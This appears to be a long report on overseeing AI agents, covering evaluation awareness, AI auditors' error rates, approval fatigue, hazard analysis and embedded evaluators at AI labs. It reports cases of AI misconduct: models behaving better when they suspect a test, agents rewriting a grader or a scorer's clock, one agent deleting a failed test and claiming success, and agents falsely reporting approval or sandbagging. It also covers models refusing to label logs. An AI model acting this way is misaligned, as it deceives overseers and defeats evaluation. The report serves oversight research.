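observed rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the test will show misbehaviour in only 1.8% of runs. If it suspects a test in 10% of its ordinary runs, it will misbehave in 18.1% of them, about ten times as often. Adding more test runs doesn't close this gap, because it only makes the estimate of the 1.8% rate more precise.

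Those rates are invented, and it is much less clear how far real models differ between the two situations. A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as usual. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs of test awareness and linked them to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made the models behave.

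One small experiment by peralice did find a large effect. Telling Fable 5.2 in one added line that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, if newer models do respond this way, a good result in an obvious test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

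When Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested early versions of Opus 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. A model might behave well because of that suspicion, but the suspicion does little to excuse bad behaviour, since the model may be wrong. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

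Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, is the technical report behind AISI's findings. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

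The best response for the three-loop company is to rely less on special tests and more on records of ordinary work. The owner can build tests from real requests, plant bugs in ordinary-looking changes, and compare the results with a random sample of everyday transcripts. If the build loop skips a required check in 1% of tests but in 8% of everyday work, it may be recognising the tests. The difference could also arise because the everyday work is harder, so the owner should compare similar tasks before concluding that the loop recognises tests.

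### Who should hold the evidence

The company needs to store every loop's records automatically, as the loop works, where no loop can change them. Loops may still read some of these records. The build loop, for example, can't repair a change without knowing which test failed. The update loop needs the tightest limits on what it reads, so that the planted bugs and held-out tests stay secret.

| Party | What it has to decide | Evidence it needs | Who should hold the evidence |
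|---|---|---|---|
| Build loop | How to repair a rejected change | Output of the failed test and the fault that the review loop identified | The test server, with read-only access for the build loop |
| Review loop | Whether to pass a change | The exact change, and results of tests that the review loop starts itself | The code host and the test server, where neither the build loop nor the update loop can edit results |
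| Update loop | Which new instructions to propose | Transcripts of ordinary work with any trace of planted bugs removed, and a pass or fail for each proposal | A logging service outside all three loops, with the held-out tests in the owner's hands |
| Owner | Whether to trust, stop or undo a loop's work | Full tool-call logs, server records, saved versions, customers' bug reports and a random sample of transcripts | The owner, in a separate account that no loop can write to, with copies made as the records arrive |

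## How reliably AI auditors read the evidence

Records that no loop can alter are useful only if somebody reads them. The owner of the three-loop company will probably have to leave most of the reading to AI agents, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. An AI auditor can miss a bad run or flag a good one. Its false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags.

### A test on labelled transcripts

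To measure these mistakes, researchers need transcripts whose contents they already know. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them. The misbehaviour they labelled was mainly reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting how it is measured) and sandbagging (deliberately hiding ability).

In a pilot study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests using GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as auditors. Under METR's prompt, the auditor gives each transcript a score from 0 to 10 and a reason, so researchers can choose the score at which a transcript counts as flagged. A lower cut-off catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught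 nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

Every auditor flagged one of the easy cases, a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming problems. The model found that its code shared a library with the grader, and it rewrote the grading function to pass every submission. It described this plan in its reasoning.

The auditors missed some trickier cases, and METR's earlier tests show how bad a miss can be. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead changed the clock that the scorer read, making the program seem to take a thousandth of the time. Although a comment in the code described the trick, the auditor, o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and said that the agent had not tampered with any timers. An auditor's specific reason therefore doesn't prove that it checked.

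Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but it would have made the results harder to compare with METR's. An owner should make sure the software records a refusal as a failed audit, because a missing verdict could otherwise be mistaken for a finding of no problems.

### Sandbagging on instruction

At the same false-positive rate, METR's best auditors in 2025 caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The reward hacking figure is imprecise because METR had only 103 natural examples. Newer models seem to have improved the detection of reward hacking much more than that of sandbagging. One likely reason is that reward hacking usually leaves traces in the code, while an agent that hides its ability may just look less able. When METR withheld the agents' written reasoning, auditors caught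 less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking.

The 80% probably also overstates how well auditors would detect real sandbagging. METR found no severe natural examples, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or avoid finishing them. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the mentions, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". An agent with its own reasons for sandbagging might not state its intent so openly.

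Auditors did worse on a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed.

MALT's tasks are also benchmark tests, not a company's ordinary work, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, limited to risky things that agents did for users "in the wild". They conclude that AI auditors detect a variety of misbehaviour fairly well, but that trying to catch every case produces more and more false alarms.

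### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company audits 100,000 runs, of which 1% are bad. An auditor that catches 80% of bad runs raises 800 real alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 99,000 good runs, it raises 4,950 false ones. Only about 14% of the 5,750 alarms are real, and the auditor misses the other 200 bad runs.

In general, if π is the share of runs that are bad, t the share of bad runs that the auditor catches and f its false-positive rate, then

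share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table shows how the same auditor would do on 100,000 runs if misbehaviour were rarer or more common.

| Bad runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 200 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 24.6% | 400 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64.0% | 2,000 |

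MALT can't show which row is realistic, because METR deliberately looked for bad runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Other agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

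One person would need nearly six months to check the 5,750 alarms at ten minutes each. Catching all 1,000 bad runs would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 14% to 17%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 45%. The owner may not be able to lower the false-positive rate by moving the score cut-off, because METR's auditors rarely gave scores between the two extremes.

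A second auditor could recheck the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 888 alarms would remain and 72% of them would be real. But the two auditors together would miss 360 bad runs, while the first auditor alone would miss 200. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, the second would repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

### Counting bad runs without finding them all

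The same auditor can be much better at estimating how common misbehaviour is. If A is the share of runs that it flags, then

π = (A − f) / (t − f)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of runs, so the estimate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. The calculation gives the correct overall rate but doesn't show which alarms are real. With 100,000 runs, chance would shift the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points either way.

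Uncertainty about the auditor's error rates is a bigger problem. If the false-positive rate on the company's own work were 6% but the owner assumed it was 5%, the owner would estimate that 2.3% of runs were bad, more than twice the true figure.

The owner can avoid relying on this rate by checking a random sample of the alarms. In a sample of 300, about 42 should be real, which suggests that about 800 of all 5,750 alarms are real. Dividing 800 by the 80% detection rate gives an estimate of 1,000 bad runs, with a margin of error of about 280. Checking the sample takes 50 hours, compared with six months for checking every alarm. The owner still has to know the detection rate, for instance from planted cases.

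Hall and Thompson likewise consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't think the models they tested are good enough when an organisation has to catch nearly every case. The owner of the three-loop company would need only an estimate to tell whether the build loop has been cutting more corners since its instructions changed.

### Raising the alarm during a run

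An auditor that reads finished transcripts is also too late to save a run. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies online auditing, in which an auditor monitors a team of agents during the run. After every step, the auditor must either let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible.

The auditor looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would still have allowed the run to succeed. In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the right answer was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted the wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged nothing, Gemini 3 Flash flagged the manager's earlier plan, and AgentForesight flagged the search agent.

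To train their auditor, Zhang and colleagues collected about 2,300 runs on coding, maths and general problem-solving. They kept a successful run as a good example only if it had no invalid tool calls and an AI judge found that every step served its goal. They made many of the bad examples by inserting an error into a good run and letting the agents continue. If the run then failed, they knew where the decisive error was. For runs that failed naturally, a majority of AI verifiers had to agree on which step contained the decisive error.

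The auditor is a small, 7-billion-parameter model. Its training began with pairs of nearly identical records, one ending just before a decisive error and the other just after it. It then trained on partial runs, where it received more reward the closer its answer was to the correct step and agent.

On runs held out from training, AgentForesight found the exact step in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of good runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models tested, found the step in 54.0% of failures but raised false alarms in 43.2% of good runs. If 200 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, AgentForesight would find the right step in 119 of them and interrupt 19 good runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would find it in 108 and interrupt 346 good runs. Small error rates add up, as with AgentCity's freezes, because the auditor gives a verdict at every step.

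AgentForesight also did best on an outside benchmark, where it found the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't measure false alarms. The 2.4% false-alarm rate comes from runs that Zhang and colleagues selected in the same way as the training data, and a company's messier work might produce more false alarms. The auditor also learned to predict task failure rather than misconduct, so it might treat an agent that passes by cheating as a success.

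### The people who receive the alarms

If only 14% of alarms are real, a person will dismiss about six false ones for every real one. Similarly, when agents keep asking for permission, people get used to approving and stop reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity both call it a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argues that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

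The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Reviewers can't solve it by checking only results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that an agent that hacks its reward can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so reviewers also have to check how it worked.

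Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, tool calls and results than a person can follow, so the person starts to rely on quick impressions. With less practice at the work itself, they lose the skill and awareness needed to step in. If developers treat a person's approval as a sign of success, training may favour agents whose work is easy to approve, such as those that write short, confident summaries.

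The first part of this argument has the most support. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

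Writing an essay differs from auditing an agent, and much of the other evidence concerns chatbots, older kinds of automation or people's own accounts of losing focus. The evidence is stronger for the claim that tired people approve too much than for the claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a potential feedback loop, not an observed one.

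*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how more human review could make a system less safe. An AI guard either allowed each of 125 actions by a coding agent or sent it to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

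Both figures are high partly because Turan chose hard cases. The result also depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, and the simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break. Still, the simulation supports sending people fewer and better-chosen alarms.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The examples below apply them to the three-loop company.

| Remedy | Example |
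|---|---|
| Make people think before they approve | The owner writes down a verdict before reading the auditor's |
| Ask for fewer decisions | The owner reviews related changes together, after automatic checks |
| Measure how well people review | The owner's review times and missed planted errors go into a log |
| Keep skills in use | The owner regularly fixes a bug without AI |
| Limit fatigue | Two people take turns, with enforced breaks |
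| Remove reasons to approve | Nobody who reviews alarms has a target for features shipped |

Some of these remedies, such as breaks and taking turns, work even when reviewers haven't noticed their judgement slipping. Others have drawbacks. Measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to assess their performance. People may also dislike systems that make them stop and think. The owner should reduce the number of false alarms first, because nobody can write a considered verdict on each of 5,750 alarms.

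Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better tools and explanations would help, but a tired reviewer may not read an explanation closely, and the explanation may be wrong. Another objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this and that training on people's approval could reward the wrong behaviour.

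### Do models favour their own family's work?

An AI auditor doesn't tire the way a human auditor does, but it may judge work that resembles its own too leniently. Earlier research found that language models tend to prefer their own text, and sometimes text by closely related models. This preference isn't always a bias, since a better model may produce better work and also recognise it. A fairer test keeps the work the same and changes only its apparent source.

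*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly on code and computer-use tasks. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done. In one test, a model in a fresh conversation had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working piece of code above a faulty one. When the model wrote and rated the code in the same response, the chance fell to 89%, mainly because it gave faulty code higher ratings.

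In another test, the models had followed hidden instructions to write insecure code. They were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own earlier work. Letting them reason more did not consistently reduce this bias.

Where the work appeared in the conversation affected the bias much more than its stated author did. Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. METR similarly found that telling an auditor which model had produced a transcript did not change how well it detected sandbagging. The bias was also weaker or absent for work that another model or a person had written. A company that tests its auditor on a fixed set of other people's mistakes may therefore overestimate how well the auditor will judge its own mistakes.

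Evidence about model families is more mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control test in which AI judges worked with text written by a Qwen model. On one identification task, a larger Qwen model scored 0.840 and a DeepSeek model 0.857, so belonging to the same family gave no advantage. A judge running the same Qwen model as the writer also did no better than DeepSeek. This is weak evidence about audits, because the judges were identifying texts, not deciding whether to excuse misconduct. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

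The three-loop company should therefore never ask the build loop to approve its own change in the same conversation where it wrote the change. A fresh session removes the strongest bias that Khullar and colleagues found, even if the reviewer runs the same model, but it doesn't remove the blind spots that the builder and reviewer share.

### Can AI oversight scale without repeating the same errors?

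Supporters of AI auditing argue that nothing else can keep up with AI models. George Mason University's Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society argues that the models are too complex, too fast and too embedded in decisions for people to oversee alone. AI auditors are also cheap. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) puts the cost of having two inexpensive models grade one coding session at about 4.4 cents, or about $4,400 for 100,000 sessions.

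Auditors can also improve with training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models with hidden behaviours, and it matched the much larger Opus 4.6. However, their first attempts taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. They had to compare investigations against each other and include models with nothing to find to get a good auditor with few false alarms. An update loop that rewarded the review loop for every bug it reported could easily cause the same problem.

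Critics argue that AI auditors will repeat one another's errors on a larger scale. Apollo Research had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. Anthropic's Claude models Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 ranked the sessions more like each other than like the reference ratings. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

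These shared tendencies can determine whether anyone is alerted. In one session, an agent had to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran the company's full production process and changed live data. The reference severity was 8 out of 10. GPT-5.5 rated it 7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both rated it 5, and Sonnet 4.6 rated it only 2, because the fix was right and nothing had broken. If a review required a score of 7 or more, adding more Claude auditors would not have triggered one.

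Apollo Research found that averaging severity scores from different models worked better than asking one model several times, and the best combinations always mixed model families. But the correlation with the reference ranking rose only from 0.90 for the best single model to 0.92 for the best three, which Apollo chose after seeing the results. AI models also produced the reference ratings, so an error shared by all the models would go undetected. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixing providers when judges had to pick the better of two responses. Severity ratings may depend more on each developer's style than such choices do.

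Critics are right that agreement among AI auditors is not enough, but other kinds of oversight also scale. Denying agents a permission or running a fixed test works as well for 100,000 runs as for 100. Human review of random samples scales too, because checking 300 alarms gives an estimate about as precise for 57,500 alarms as for 5,750.

Sampling the alarms can't reveal the bad runs that every auditor misses, and sampling the remaining runs would reveal few of them. In the example, 200 of the 94,250 runs that raised no alarm are bad, so a person who read 300 of the 94,250 at random would find fewer than one bad run on average. To find the rest, the owner needs evidence that doesn't depend on the auditors' reading, such as customers' bug reports and other systems' security logs.

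## Who has the final say in an organisation

Bug reports and security logs are useful only if somebody has the authority to act on them. At the three-loop company, the owner has that authority. A large AI developer may publish rules for stopping an agent without naming anyone who can order a stop.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for gaps of this kind. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk organisation SaferAI, modelled a generic developer whose staff use coding agents on the company's own software. They based the model on public documents, mostly from leading AI companies. They assumed that the developer already had sandboxes, monitors and human code review, and looked for ways that people could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the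 agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The team used three methods of hazard analysis from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. Older methods usually trace an accident to a part that broke. These three can also find accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

### Powers that nobody is named to hold

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), works from a written description of how a system should run. An analyst lists the control actions in the description, such as granting access or pausing a model, and checks whether each has someone to take it and whether that person has a way to learn what is happening. Missing information counts as a finding. The analyst then compares the description with other evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement as supported, violated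 or unknown.

The first step produced about 50 findings. The public documents described access controls, monitoring and code review in some detail, but said much less about who governs them. Four control actions had no named holder:

- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

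The documents named someone who could expand a model's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit was finished, but no one who could reduce it again. They also did not specify who writes the rules that the sandboxes and access controls enforce. If no one has that job, the rules could loosen gradually, perhaps without anyone noticing, because code review examines one change at a time.

A company may have people in all these jobs without saying so, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But outsiders can't check whether a power is in use if they don't know who holds it. Employees may have the same problem in an emergency if internal documents are equally vague.

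### Orders that arrive too late

The second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines what happens when somebody does have the power. An analyst draws the organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives orders to a person, program or machine and receives feedback on the results. The analyst then asks how harm could result if the controller gave each order, failed to give it or gave it at the wrong time.

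*From Silos to Systems* (2024) divides an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the action, what is wrong with it, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. In an example from Carlucci and colleagues, the safety team orders an agent's shutdown too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. The hazard is that the company's safeguards don't match what the model can do.

Nothing has to break for this to happen. An order to stop prevents harm only if

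d + a + s < h

where d is the time it takes to detect the problem, a the time to authorise a stop, s the time to carry it out and h the time before the harm occurs. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. Suppose authorisation then takes 20 minutes and the shutdown takes one. The order takes effect after 51 minutes, when an agent that acts every ten seconds could have taken about 300 more actions.

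Cutting the monitor's delay to one minute would still leave 22 minutes before the agent is stopped, nearly all of it spent waiting for permission. If the person on duty could also stop the agent without asking, the total would fall to about two minutes. A company that buys a faster monitor but keeps the same approval process may therefore gain less than it expects.

### Safeguards that weaken together

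Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that builds up through ordinary work. They map how each activity's output affects the others, then consider what happens when several activities are at the poor end of their acceptable range at once. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns.

Safeguards can weaken together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure to work faster. If four independent safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous changes, one dangerous change in 10,000 would pass all four. If each came to miss 20%, 16 in 10,000 would pass, so doubling each safeguard's miss rate would make the company's risk 16 times as high.

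In the second pattern, a new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old one. In the third, agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what looks normal, so an agent's habitual mistake can end up in the tests that should catch it.

The fourth pattern affects careful reviewers too. A person who reads an agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code matches the explanation, and may never ask whether the agent should have made the change at all. At the three-loop company, the owner could hide the build loop's explanation until the reviewer has written down what the change does.

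These patterns are hypotheses about real companies. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data. They used language models to suggest some of the candidate patterns and scenarios, and they note that other analysts might draw the system differently. FRAM also assumes everyone is trying to do the job well, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The findings about missing names are firmer, since anyone can check them against the published documents.

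Evidence of drift has to come from inside the company. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agents' code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

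AI companies have begun to admit auditors who could collect such data. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting a team of them and compared their role to that of the supervisors regulators place in banks.

Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work. Each evaluator's access, reporting and funding therefore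 depend on what it can negotiate.

In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes six people with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

OpenAI signed its first agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Transluce's and Apollo's terms at OpenAI. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's are as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

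| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Internal tools, and whatever staff share as they would with colleagues | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
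| What they may publish | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Results on released models only | Two reports, but nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
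| What they may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | Whether they affected the conclusions | How they affected the conclusions |

These rights let the evaluators look, ask and publish, but not stop a training run, a release or an agent. Transluce comes closest to having a route to an override, because it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its findings without redactions. Any decision to act would still belong to OpenAI or its board.

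METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

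The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious limit. Companies use unreleased models on their own software, and Carlucci and colleagues see the risk of losing control in that use. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will see results only for models it can already use.

### How the terms shape the findings

METR's earlier work on Anthropic shows how much such terms can matter. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and although METR approved the final text, readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

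In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Readers therefore received METR's full reasoning. But METR could judge only the case Anthropic chose to make, much as an auditor at the three-loop company would if it read only the build loop's summary.

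A careful reader can still find faults in a report. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

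The assessment METR published in November had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

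The public can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main published measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

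Anthropic said it was redacting information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help others speed up theirs. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists would be most useful for evidence like this, and they can't examine it.

The redactions were possible because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, which began in August. The terms announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories. Сизов gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. Later assessments may therefore reveal more, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

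METR's access changed what the public learned about Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

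The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

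### Are these evaluators independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei's pledge but before Anthropic announced the terms, and raises three main objections.

Gyges questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme supported by a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but can't show that anyone intended the money for METR.

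The second objection is that METR has too few people. It has told the press that it employs about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic came to about 27 person-weeks. Six embedded staff can do more, but they will probably still have to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

Gyges's third objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank supervisor works for the government, and a bank cannot make the supervisor leave. Anthropic invited METR in, and Gyges expects METR's staff to know that the company can remove them if they cause trouble.

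METR and Anthropic have partly answered the question of who has the final say. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. It has also brought in Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, so METR is not its only evaluator. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify.

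METR's record also suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. It criticised the February report and questioned the August one. But both times it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither case shows what METR would do if it thought Anthropic should stop a project, or how Anthropic would respond.

An evaluator without authority can still be useful. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, because having to show its records to an outsider made it look at them again. Gyges is still right that the comparison with banking is overstated, because none of the announced terms protects METR from dismissal the way a bank supervisor is protected.

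According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also says a serious investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell short of this because it could not run the model behind most of the attack and many transcripts had gaps. Readers can use the list to judge later investigations, whoever carries them out.

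### Evidence before certificates

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that talk of auditing and verifying safety claims is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore don't yet have a standard for certifying a company as safe.

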